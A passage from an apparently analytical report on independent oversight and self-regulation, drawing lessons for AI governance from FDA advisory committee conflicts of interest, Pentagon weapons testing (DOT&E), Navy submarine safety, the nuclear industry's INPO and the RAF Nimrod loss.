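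Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that the law sharply reduced members' average expertise and led to more votes for approval. Campaigners against conflicts had expected fewer, since they thought company money was pushing members to approve drugs. Cooper and Golec also found that expertise predicted members' votes better than financial ties did. Under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, members with ties were slightly more likely to vote for approval, but under a broader definition they were less likely to.

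The drop in expertise is the more convincing of the two effects. Members with waivers had stronger academic records, so removing them would lower the average unless the FDA found equally accomplished replacements. But the law was one of several changes. In 2008 the FDA lowered the largest financial interest it would waive from $100,000 to $50,000. A new administration took office in 2009, and its FDA commissioner told staff to "search far and wide" for experts without conflicts.

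These other changes seem to have mattered. The law would still have allowed waivers for 13 per cent of participants in 2012, yet by 2010 only 3 per cent of meetings had any member with a conflict. Congress removed the limit in 2012, but according to GAO, fewer than 4 per cent of participants had waivers in any year from 2015 to 2024. The FDA seems to have chosen a much stricter policy than the law required.

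It is harder to know why members voted for approval more often. Committees review different drugs each year, and companies may have brought stronger applications after 2008. The FDA may also have changed which drugs it sent to committees. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these explanations from the loss of expertise.

Committees that had few ties to begin with could provide a better comparison. Between 2001 and 2004, members of the anaesthetics committee disclosed a tie in 51 per cent of their appearances, compared with 10 per cent on the reproductive health committee. If the exclusions caused the increase in votes for approval, the increase should have been much larger on the anaesthetics committee. If it was the same on both, something else was probably the cause.

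To tell whether members who vote for approval more often vote worse, researchers need to know which drugs deserved approval. Golec and Cooper used the FDA's final decision as the benchmark. They found that when the FDA approved a drug, members with conflicts of interest were about 40 per cent less likely than others to have opposed it. But the FDA knew how the committee had voted when it decided, and it could share any bias those members had.

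A drug's later safety record is a more independent benchmark. Golec and Cooper describe a study by Susan Moffitt of new drugs that companies submitted to the FDA between 1986 and 2009. The drugs that went to a committee were less likely to need serious safety warnings later, but warnings were more common when the committee had included members with conflicts of interest. This suggests the opposite of the evidence on expertise. It may also reflect differences between the drugs, if the FDA granted more waivers for difficult cases that badly needed specialists.

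Many of the people who measured these conflicts worked for organisations with an interest in the answer. The FDA paid for both Eastern Research Group reports, which broadly supported its use of waivers. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, which had threatened to sue the FDA for more disclosure. When Golec and Cooper's 2015 report was published, a lawyer at the drug company Pfizer sat on the board that reviews the publishing institute's work. These ties are a good reason to give more weight to results that appear in several of the studies, though they don't make the findings wrong.

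### Patients and the people who speak for them

Patients have a more personal stake in a drug than the scientists on the committee, because they may badly want a new treatment and will also suffer its side effects. In *Surprising Conflicts of Advisory Committee Speakers*, Pham-Kanter calls them "natural allies" of drug companies because many want more treatments to be available. A patient can therefore have a strong interest in approval without receiving any money.

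Some patient representatives belong to groups that take money from drug companies. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers the 98 patient representatives and 39 consumer representatives who attended 234 drug committee meetings between 2013 and 2022. Kanter and Mankowitz searched for each person's active roles in patient groups and medical charities, then checked who had donated to those organisations in the year of the meeting.

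At 38 per cent of the meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in a group that received drug company money. At 10.7 per cent, the sponsor of the drug under review had funded the group. The share varied widely between committees. The consumer representative on the committee for nervous system drugs had such a tie at 89 per cent of meetings.

These figures are probably too low, because Kanter and Mankowitz assumed a group had no drug company donors if they couldn't find any. But the figures don't distinguish a charity that gets an occasional donation from one that would close without the industry's money. Kanter and Mankowitz also didn't test whether the representatives with ties voted differently, so there is no evidence yet that the donations affected the votes.

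Representatives often didn't mention these roles at the meetings. The FDA treats them as an appearance issue, so it may have known about some and authorised the person to take part without telling the public. It may have missed others. The form that members fill in covers such issues under "Other Involvements", a section that takes up about 2 per cent of the form and doesn't explicitly mention roles in patient groups.

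Members of the public who speak at the meetings face even fewer rules. The FDA encourages them to disclose their ties but doesn't require it. From 2001 to 2004, Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a sponsor had flown a speaker in. At the 17 opioid meetings that GAO examined, 28 of the 137 public presentations included no statement about financial interests.

The evidence linking financial ties to support for a product is much stronger for public speakers than for committee members. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand (2026), in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies of meetings between 1997 and 2022. The results for committee members were mixed, and some studies showed no significant link between ties and votes. Public speakers with financial ties were consistently more likely to support the product, with odds ratios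 between 3.0 and 6.1.

A drug company can pay for patients its drug has helped to travel to the meeting, while patients who had a bad reaction have to pay their own way. The committee will then hear too many good experiences, even if every speaker is honest and the free trip changes nobody's mind. A company that sells AI software could do the same by sending its happiest customers to a public hearing on safety standards.

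In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from the committees wherever the law allowed, citing low public trust. These representatives couldn't vote, so removing them could change the discussion but not directly change a result. The announcement also didn't address the less visible ties that Kanter and Mankowitz found among patient and consumer representatives, who usually can vote.

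### How far the comparison with AI users goes

Among AI users, as on drug committees, the people with the most relevant experience often have ties to the product. If a regulator excluded every hospital with a contract for a company's sepsis software, it would probably lose expertise, as the FDA seems to have done after 2007. Whether it would also make worse decisions is as uncertain for AI as for drugs.

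Pham-Kanter's results suggest that it may matter whether someone has ties to one company or several. A police force that buys all its face-recognition software from one supplier might resist a stricter standard more than a force that could easily switch to a competitor. But this is only an analogy, and even on drug advisory committees it is uncertain whether ties to one company affect votes differently from ties to several.

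The comparison fails because nearly all the studies looked at ties to the company that makes a drug, not at reliance on the drug itself. A committee member who treats cancer patients with no treatments left has a strong reason to want a new drug approved, much as a detective has a reason to want more leads. If that doctor has no shares or consulting fees, the voting studies would count them as having no conflict of interest.

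Both groups in the studies could therefore include people who depend on the product. If wanting a new treatment makes most doctors on a committee more lenient, comparing those who have company money with those who don't won't reveal it. So the weak effects of financial ties are no reason to worry less about AI users whose stake comes from their work.

The drug studies also involve fairly small financial interests. The median interest among members with waivers in the 2007 report was $14,500, and the FDA had already recused people with the most serious conflicts. A hospital that has built an AI system into its wards may have far more at stake.

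Committee members also have less power than many AI users. A typical member is one of about a dozen people who vote on a question the FDA wrote, and the FDA can ignore the result. In terms of the delegation model, the committee only gives advice, whereas the British police chiefs set their own face-recognition threshold.

Another difference is that patients get both the benefit and the side effects of a drug, so a patient representative has some reason to be cautious as well as eager. That makes patients more like an aircrew testing its own autopilot than like the police, whose software mostly harms people outside the force.

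An early version of Cooper and Golec's paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, provides the closest evidence on stakes other than money. Members' expertise and links to advocacy groups explained their votes better than financial ties did, making some members more likely to vote for approval and others less likely. An interest in a cause may therefore influence experts more than consulting fees do, but the FDA's waivers cover only financial interests. Researchers could test for dependence more directly by comparing the votes of doctors who treat a disease with those of statisticians on the same committee, who see the same evidence but have no patients waiting for the drug.

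## What does an independent weapons test office add?

The US armed forces test the weapons they want, unlike doctors on an FDA advisory committee, who may want a new drug for their patients but don't run its trials. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each have an operational test agency. The small Pentagon office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which is outside the four services, has overseen their tests and reported to Congress since 1983. DOT&E lost about half of its staff in 2025, which gives some idea of what happens to testing when an independent check weakens.

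### Who decides what in a weapons test

Contractors, laboratories and Pentagon organisations run developmental tests while engineers are still changing a weapon's design. The service's test agency then runs operational tests in realistic combat conditions before the Pentagon buys the weapon in large numbers. According to GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), DOT&E oversees all major programmes by law and can add others.

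| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| What to test and how to measure it | The programme's managers and the test agency draft the plans, and DOT&E approves them |
| Who runs the test | The service's test agency |
| Who operates the weapon | Serving troops like those who will use it in combat |
| Whether the weapon works | The test agency and DOT&E each write an assessment |
| Whether to start full production | Acquisition officials, who develop and buy weapons |
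| Who sees the results | The defence secretary and Congress, and the public if the report is unclassified |

Troops use the weapon during the test, and testers record whether the troops can operate it, how often it breaks and whether they complete the mission. Even if the troops like the weapon, they can't declare that it has passed.

DOT&E assesses whether a weapon is "effective" and whether it is "suitable". An effective weapon lets typical troops accomplish their mission against the threats they expect to face. A suitable one is reliable, safe and practical to maintain and supply in the field.

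The office is outside the chain of command of the people who develop and test weapons, but it is part of the defence secretary's staff. It is therefore independent of the Army and the Navy, but much less independent of the secretary.

### Sergeant York and the Bradley

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) after reports that acquisition officials had a conflict of interest in overseeing operational tests, according to GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997). Poor tests had let the services field weapons that performed badly. GAO's *Weapon Performance* (1986), which looked back to 1970, found 32 cases of tests that didn't adequately reproduce combat conditions. In 25 cases the test objectives, criteria or plans were incomplete, unclear or missing.

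The best-known failure was the Sergeant York, an automated anti-aircraft gun also called DIVAD. By late 1984 it had come to symbolise "rigged tests", as Washington Monthly's *Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die* (1984) put it. Its sensors were supposed to find a helicopter's spinning blades, but in one test they picked out the exhaust fan of a field latrine, according to congressional investigators cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Shooting Down a Loser*.

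Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger ordered $54 million of tests of the DIVAD gun in battlefield conditions, and the new office monitored them. Time reported that the office's director, Jack Krings, found the gun "not operationally effective". Weinberger cancelled it in August 1985, saying it offered only "marginal improvements" over existing weapons, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985). The Pentagon had already paid $1.8 billion for 65 guns, so a realistic test before production could have saved much of that money.

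The dispute over the M2 Bradley, an armoured vehicle that carries infantry into battle, was about what would happen to the soldiers inside if an enemy hit it. James Burton, an Air Force colonel, wanted testers to fire real weapons at Bradleys loaded with fuel and ammunition. His tests forced the Army to change the vehicle's armour and fire protection, according to *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing Benefits* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a nonprofit that campaigns for strict weapons testing. The law now requires such "live-fire" tests for major weapons, and DOT&E oversees them too.

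The Army used the Bradley, and its own soldiers would have died in a badly protected one. That danger still didn't lead to a realistic test, probably because the officials who ran the programme weren't the infantry who would ride in the vehicle.

### What troops find that engineers miss

A missile can meet its specifications when an engineer fires it from a test stand and still fail after soldiers have carried it. DOT&E required troops to carry the Javelin, a portable anti-tank missile, a realistic distance before firing it. Some then failed to leave the launch tube because the wiring around an external restraining pin was badly designed. The Army redesigned the part before soldiers had to depend on the missile in combat.

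Expert operators can also hide a weapon's faults by working around them. When the Air Force tested a new radar for its AWACS surveillance aircraft, DOT&E insisted on crews typical of those who would fly the aircraft and excluded people who had worked on the earlier engineering tests. It also had service personnel trained to extract the test data, so the contractor no longer handled evidence about its own product.

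DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E* covers 75 operational tests in the 2015 fiscal year. In 48 of them, testers saw problems serious enough to count against the weapon, and in 29 they found serious problems that nobody had known about. Of the 20 new problems with suitability, seven came from poor reliability in the field and seven from training or manuals. One helicopter's manual correctly listed the time needed for each step in restarting a defensive system after a fault. Only a realistic test showed that the steps together could leave the crew at risk for an extended time during a mission.

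These figures are good evidence for realistic tests but weaker evidence for an independent office. DOT&E decided which problems were serious, and it has an interest in showing that tests find them. The service agencies ran the tests themselves, so they might have found many of the same faults without its supervision. Most of the problems were known before the operational tests began, and the programmes had often planned to fix them later.

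### Does the office improve the tests?

In a 1997 review of 13 weapons programmes, GAO tried to separate DOT&E's contribution from that of the services. The office's involvement led to more testing, or plans for it, in eight programmes and to more realistic tests in nine. In five, DOT&E reached a different conclusion from the service's testers, often a less favourable one.

| Weapon | What the service wanted | What DOT&E insisted on | What the test showed |
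|---|---|---|---|
| C-17 transport aircraft | To leave mass parachute drops until after the decision on full production | A drop with part of a brigade before the decision | Turbulence behind aircraft in close formation could collapse parachutes |
| Javelin missile | To rely on technical tests after more than 50 design changes | Another operational test before full production | The changes hadn't made the missile unsuitable for combat |
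| M1A2 tank | No further operational test | A further test of its reliability and safety | The turret still moved without a command, and the Army later fixed it |
| Longbow Apache helicopter | No direct comparison with the older Apache | Exercises with both models | The new model had no friendly-fire incidents, against 34 for the old one |

The Apache and Javelin results favoured the weapons. A strict test can therefore help a service with a good product, by giving Congress a better reason to fund the weapon than the service's own enthusiasm.

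The review has no comparison group of similar programmes without DOT&E, so some of these improvements might have happened anyway. The review could also understate the office's effect, because a service that expects DOT&E to reject a weak plan may write a better one from the start, and GAO had no way to measure this.

An earlier GAO study, *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* (1988), was much more critical. It found that five years after Congress created DOT&E as an independent office, the tests it oversaw weren't yet good enough to assess weapons and tended to make them look better than they would in combat.

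By 1997 most of the services' own testers supported DOT&E, though they often thought it asked for too much. Some told GAO that they found it easier to express unpopular views when DOT&E separately backed them. In Moreno de Barreda's model of expert advice, an outsider with information of its own can make an expert less forthcoming. The service testers described the opposite effect. This may be because the model leaves out the expert's superiors, while a tester who doubts a weapon has to tell colleagues who want to buy it.

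However, the Pentagon can ignore DOT&E's findings. It approved full production of the M1A2 tank after the office had called the tank unsuitable, and of the C-17 despite immature software and failed airdrop objectives. It also approved Joint STARS, a surveillance aircraft that had met only 18 of 71 performance criteria in testing. DOT&E told Congress about these problems but couldn't require anyone to fix them before production.

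### Does testing delay weapons?

Programme managers have complained for decades that DOT&E slows their programmes and makes them more expensive. In 1993 a Pentagon advisory panel concluded that the office was promoting unnecessary oversight and demanding too much detail.

GAO examined the complaint in 2015. DOT&E had overseen 454 programmes over the previous five fiscal years, and the services named 42 that had serious disputes with it. Because the services were making the complaint, they probably didn't leave out many bad cases. Over the same period, DOT&E approved 620 test plans and rejected 14, some of which it accepted after changes.

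GAO then studied 10 of the worst disputes. It found that DOT&E had raised valid concerns in all 10, and that only three had led or could lead to large costs or delays. One of those three was about whether a new Navy destroyer could shoot down missiles at close range. Firing realistic missiles at a crewed ship is too dangerous, so DOT&E wanted the Navy to fit the radar and combat system to an unmanned ship. This would have cost $320 million to $470 million, although the Navy might have recovered about $230 million by reusing the equipment. The Navy preferred to combine cheaper tests with computer models.

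Another dispute concerned a test that sets off an explosive charge near a new aircraft carrier to see what breaks. The test could have delayed the ship's deployment by one to six months. The Navy first wanted to wait and test the next carrier, five to seven years later, and then offered to test the first one after it had deployed. DOT&E objected that the crew would sail into danger before anyone had looked for the faults.

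DOT&E is also biased in such disputes. Acquisition officials have to balance performance, cost and schedule, but DOT&E is responsible only for testing performance, and the programmes pay for most of the tests. It therefore has reason to ask for more testing than is worthwhile, just as the programmes have reason to ask for less. In 2011 DOT&E looked at 78 programmes and found that operational testing made up about 1 per cent of a programme's total cost on average. This is DOT&E's own estimate, but a separate Pentagon assessment that year found no significant evidence that testers typically caused unplanned costs or delays.

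These studies don't count the harm to troops who have to fight with older equipment while they wait. But the Pentagon could also save time by testing earlier. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations on testing policy, including involving testers in programme planning and asking users for feedback throughout. The Pentagon fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one.

### The cut of May 2025

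In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*. He also ended most of its contract support, which had employed 100 to 200 people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. GAO's figures differ because they count authorised civilian posts. DOT&E had 126 of these before the cut, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

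Hegseth wrote in his memo that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year. In a speech that November, he defended a wider overhaul of weapons buying by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that troops would be safer with a less-tested weapon now than with a better-tested one later.

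A former senior defence official told Defense One that the cut was unlikely to make equipment less safe, because the services have their own large testing organisations. The official would have worried more about a change to the testing standards. Another former official, who served under Trump, doubted that "a couple of handfuls of people" could do everything the law requires of DOT&E. That remark appears in a letter from members of the two armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

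A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the test office's capacity for oversight. The office's action officers, who follow individual weapons programmes, had more programmes to cover, some in fields they didn't know well. They also lost access to a contractor's store of test data for about two months.

DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. Some of the removed programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about two to almost six. By January 2026, when GAO counted 45 posts, it had fallen to just under four.

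DOT&E's deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equal in standing to a two-star general. The office replaced them with lower-ranking staff, who may find it harder to contradict a general about a favourite weapon. DOT&E oversaw only 15 of about 110 projects on a faster route for developing weapons, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Action officers feared that the services could use this route to avoid legally required tests.

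GAO found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but it found no confirmed case of this happening. A year is too short to tell whether it will, because a weapon can take years to go from testing to use in war. The action officers also had a personal reason to say that the cuts had done harm, although the staff and programme figures support their account of the workload.

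A good way to test the effect of the cut to DOT&E would be to compare later breakdowns and accidents among weapons that left the oversight list with those among similar weapons that stayed on it. This comparison could mislead if the office had mainly dropped the programmes it considered safest. Counting reported faults would be a weaker test, because DOT&E is one of the main bodies that report them. If it found fewer after the cut, the weapons might have improved, or the office might have had too few people to find them.

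The cut shows that an office can be independent of the services it checks and still depend on the secretary. Congress responded in the 2026 defence act by requiring the secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to do its legal duties. By the end of July 2026, though, all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, according to the lawmakers' letter. This made it harder for the public to check the services' claims about their weapons.

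### Who tests military AI?

The services' test agencies also run operational tests of AI in weapons and other military systems. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), DOT&E's guidance for these tests, tells the agencies to keep a separate set of test data that the developer never sees, including unfamiliar and faulty inputs. A target-recognition system that had only memorized the developer's examples would probably do badly on this set. Testers also get access to the training data and must try attacks such as data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts that data.

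The manual treats the operator as part of the system. Testers check whether troops can predict what the AI will do, understand its decisions and react when it behaves unexpectedly. The British police relied on officers to catch the face-recognition software's mistakes. A test under the manual would have to measure how well the officers did this, but the National Physical Laboratory's test didn't.

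Civilians get less attention. The manual describes system safety as preventing unnecessary harm to "users, equipment, or other systems". Testers must also consider the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which call for systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences. But DOT&E's main job is to find out whether a weapon works for the troops who use it, and a weapon could pass that test and still seriously endanger people who live near the target.

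The manual doesn't apply to generative AI, which includes chatbots, or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. DOT&E planned to add both once the testing methods had matured. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, which oversees developmental testing, likewise describes the methods for testing AI as "still emerging" in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*.

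The Pentagon isn't waiting for these methods. In January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. The strategy calls for giving the armed forces the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and giving three million military and civilian staff access to leading models. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a model may not do what its users intend.

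The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate. It creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. The board belongs to the research and engineering office, which also issued the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), so the same office advises on how to test AI and can excuse people from testing it. But under DOT&E's manual, exceptions for systems on the oversight list need DOT&E's approval. The strategy doesn't explain what happens if the board wants to waive a test and DOT&E doesn't.

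A reasonable argument for some waivers is that a year-long test is of little use if the developer replaces the model every few months, and the manual says that testing must keep pace with development. But the strategy also tells officials to rank AI projects by speed and impact, and a board whose purpose is to remove barriers has little reason to keep a useful test if it is slow.

The board can't waive DOT&E's legal power to approve operational test plans for the programmes DOT&E oversees. This protects weapons on the oversight list, but a chatbot that the Pentagon buys as a commercial service may never be added to it. For such tools, the strategy relies on "continuous field experimentation", with troops giving feedback within days. It also bases future funding mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. Troops' liking for an AI system could therefore help keep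 it in service, whereas it can't get a missile through an operational test.

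## Have operators of dangerous equipment regulated themselves safely?

DOT&E oversees weapons tests from outside the armed services, but the US Navy writes and enforces its own rules for submarine and reactor safety. It has had very few submarine disasters in the past sixty years. American nuclear power companies, which inspect each other's plants, also have a good record. But Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) and the US space agency NASA judged the safety of their own craft too, and both lost craft to dangers that their safety checks should have caught. NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, and the RAF lost a Nimrod aircraft in 2006.

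### The Navy's rules for its submarines

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a sea trial off Cape Cod, killing all 129 people aboard. Two months later the Navy started its Submarine Safety Program, SUBSAFE, which is still in use, according to Naval Sea Systems Command. SUBSAFE has a narrow purpose, which Eccles (2013) describes in *Submarine Safety in the U. S. Navy* as keeping water out of the hull and making sure the crew can control a flood and recover from it.

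The Columbia Accident Investigation Board studied the Navy's SUBSAFE requirements for submarines as a possible model for NASA. According to the board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the manager of a submarine programme, who has to worry about cost and schedule, can't relax a SUBSAFE requirement without approval from both the organisation with final authority over the technical requirements and the one that checks compliance. The Navy grants few waivers. After the Thresher sank, it also limited how deep each submarine could dive and how it could manoeuvre until the boat passed an independent recertification.

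All these organisations belong to the Navy. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that his own office, which was responsible for the Navy's ship design and engineering, was the authority for SUBSAFE's technical requirements. SUBSAFE is therefore independent of the people who must deliver a submarine on time, but not of the Navy.

A second organisation, Naval Reactors, is responsible from design to disposal for the nuclear reactors that power the submarines and some other warships. It belongs to both the Navy and the Department of Energy. The fleet runs the reactors from day to day, but within limits set by an independent division of Naval Reactors.

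NASA (2003) sent a team to find out how this worked. The team found that critical decisions needed the agreement of the programme manager and every relevant technical manager, so in principle one engineer's objection could delay a decision. Naval Reactors had no separate safety office, and the team concluded that it didn't need one because safety was already part of everyone's job. The Columbia board similarly thought it important that the engineers in charge of the technical requirements, rather than inspectors, were responsible for safety.

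Naval Reactors also tries to make disagreement normal. If nobody objects to a proposal, managers have to look for its weaknesses themselves. The director serves for at least eight years, long enough to live with the results of many decisions. Between 1996 and 2003, more than 5,000 of the programme's staff took a course on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The Columbia board noted that NASA hadn't used any of its own accidents to train new engineers in this way.

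By 2003 the Navy's reactors had run for a total of more than 5,500 years without a reactor accident. If accidents happen at random and at a steady rate, the true rate is probably below about one per 1,800 reactor-years. The evidence for SUBSAFE is weaker. The Navy lost three submarines outside combat between 1949 and 1963 and has lost only one since, the USS Scorpion in 1968, which didn't have SUBSAFE certification. That is a big improvement, but there were few losses to compare, and later submarines were probably better in other ways too.

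### Nuclear companies that inspect each other

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel appointed by President Jimmy Carter recommended that the industry create a body to oversee its own safety, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to CISAC's *Self-Regulatory Lessons From the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, they gave it significant authority over plant operations and training.

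INPO inspects each plant with teams that include staff on loan from other companies, so the people who inspect a control room have often worked in one. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a research institute in Washington, the industry helps develop INPO's standards, but INPO makes the final decision and aims for excellence, not just compliance with the law.

James Ellis, a retired admiral and former head of INPO, says that INPO's ways of holding plants to account include numerical grades, follow-up actions, pressure from the rest of the industry and insurance rates. The grades are confidential, but the companies' chief executives see plants ranked from best to worst in a closed session at INPO's annual conference, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The executive whose plant ranks last must therefore face peers who know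 its ranking and could be harmed by its poor performance.

An accident at one nuclear plant harms every company that owns a reactor. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees's best-known history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), takes its title from this idea. Part of the shared risk is financial. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owners of US reactors share the cost of a major accident at any of them. Devanney, who supports nuclear power and scorns its official regulator, argues that Three Mile Island made the companies realise they were insuring each other. Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance, even though membership is voluntary in theory.

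This arrangement reduces the usual problem of users passing harm on to others. A nuclear accident would harm people who live near the plant, but it would also be so expensive and so public that the whole industry has a reason to prevent it. The industry has less reason to prevent harm that nobody would notice or trace back to a plant. Because the companies share a reputation, they also have a reason to keep bad grades secret, so people who live near a badly run plant may not know that the industry ranks it last.

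INPO is not fully independent, because the plants fund it and chief executives and other senior managers from the industry sit on its board. Ellis nevertheless describes it as independent of its board, its members and the regulator. The claim is plausible because most of the companies want INPO to be hard on the worst plant, even if that plant's owner doesn't. But if a strict rule were expensive for all the companies, they would all have a reason to weaken it, and INPO depends on them for its money and its board.

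INPO also works alongside a government regulator, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO can embarrass a company or affect its insurance, but the NRC licenses reactors and can order one to shut down. A company that ignored INPO would still have to satisfy the NRC.

The US hasn't had a worse nuclear power accident since Three Mile Island, and Rees describes the industry's self-regulation as surprisingly successful. It is hard to know how much credit INPO deserves, because every company joined, which leaves no similar plants outside it to compare, and the NRC was regulating them throughout. There was also only one accident that serious before INPO existed, so the absence of another can't show much about INPO's effect.

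In 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig caused the worst offshore oil spill in US history. As in nuclear power, one company's accident affected the others, because the government temporarily stopped all exploratory drilling in deep water. Bill Reilly, co-chairman of the commission that investigated the spill, said that "an INPO-like facility very strongly backed by a regulatory authority" could help, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). The commission's final report recommended an industry safety body as a supplement to stronger regulation, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*.

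INPO may be hard to copy. Ellis gave a talk at Stanford with a title about why it can't be replicated. One likely reason is that most US power companies in 1979 had a local monopoly and lost little by telling each other about their mistakes. Oil companies compete for the same fields and contracts, so they have more to hide from inspectors who work for their competitors.

### The Nimrod's safety case

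On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. Leaking fuel had touched a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official review. His summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the danger to design changes that the manufacturers made between about 1969 and 1989. The RAF had a good chance to find the problem between 2001 and 2005, when the Ministry of Defence was preparing a safety case for the Nimrod. A safety case is a document that identifies how a machine could kill people and explains how its operator controls those risks.

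The ministry's Nimrod project team gave the first two phases of the work to BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer. BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", including the fire hazard that later destroyed XV230. At meetings in 2004 it gave the impression that it had finished the job. The project team didn't read BAE's reports carefully before signing them off, and it later classed the fire hazard as "tolerable". Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

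The ministry had also hired QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as an independent adviser. QinetiQ sent someone who hadn't been properly briefed to the most important meeting, asked no intelligent questions and approved BAE's work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave called QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". QinetiQ had been part of the ministry until its privatisation, and a parliamentary committee later criticised its position as a trusted adviser, according to IT Pro's *Qinetiq deal cost taxpayers £100 million*.

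QinetiQ was a separate company from BAE and didn't fly the Nimrod, so it was formally independent of both the developer and the user. But the project team was its customer, and a customer that wants a signature may not welcome a long list of problems. Haddon-Cave's findings also suggest that QinetiQ's independence was useless because it didn't read the evidence. It never established what its role was, and nobody made sure that it had done the work.

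Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, told a nuclear industry conference that none of the aircrew or engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, helped to write the aircraft's safety case, and very few knew it existed. The head of the RAF's Air Command had pointed out that air and ground crews knew most about how the aircraft flew and had "the greatest personal interest" in its safety. The RAF therefore judged its own equipment without using its crews' knowledge, even though such knowledge is the main argument for letting users judge their own equipment.

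Haddon-Cave found the same habit outside the armed forces. An earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash in London had heard that rail operators relied too much on consultants to write their safety cases. A senior railway inspector told the inquiry that using outsiders this way was "completely ineffective".

Financial pressure distracted the ministry from safety. The organisation responsible for maintaining military equipment had a goal of cutting its costs by 20 per cent in five years. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's review, quotes a former senior RAF officer who recalled that officers once had to master airworthiness, but that by 2004 their careers depended on controlling the budget. In 1998 an RAF team had warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do as much as before with far fewer people and fewer working aircraft. Officials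 dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The ministry later abolished the post of the RAF's chief engineer and let its flight safety inspectorate disappear.

### What Britain changed after the Nimrod

Haddon-Cave recommended a separate authority to regulate the safety of military aircraft, and told the ministry to stop outsourcing safety cases to industry. The regulator would own a short "risk case" for each type of aircraft, and frontline operators and maintainers would have a major role in writing it. He chose the name "risk case" because "safety case" encouraged people to assume that the aircraft was safe and then argue that it was.

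Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*, noted with approval that the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. The Military Aviation Authority began work on 1 April 2010 under a three-star officer. Engineers responsible for an aircraft's safety can now contact the authority without going through their commanders. The ministry also named officers as "duty holders", who are personally responsible for the risks to life in the flying they oversee.

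The services kept some of their power. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, an annex to a review of the authority's early years, records that each service still decides when to release an aircraft for use. Duty holders can also exceed an aircraft's approved limits to meet an operational need, under rules the authority writes. Such waivers make sense in war, when staying within the limits could kill more people than exceeding them.

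Haddon-Cave had asked for a protected budget, but the ministry agreed only "in principle" and made the Military Aviation Authority bid for money through the usual planning process. By 2012 the authority had never had a full staff. It is still part of the defence ministry and, by its own account, a two-star director now leads it within the Defence Safety Authority. The audit panel mainly checked whether the ministry had carried out the recommendations, so its findings don't show how much safer military flying became.

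### How NASA lost Columbia

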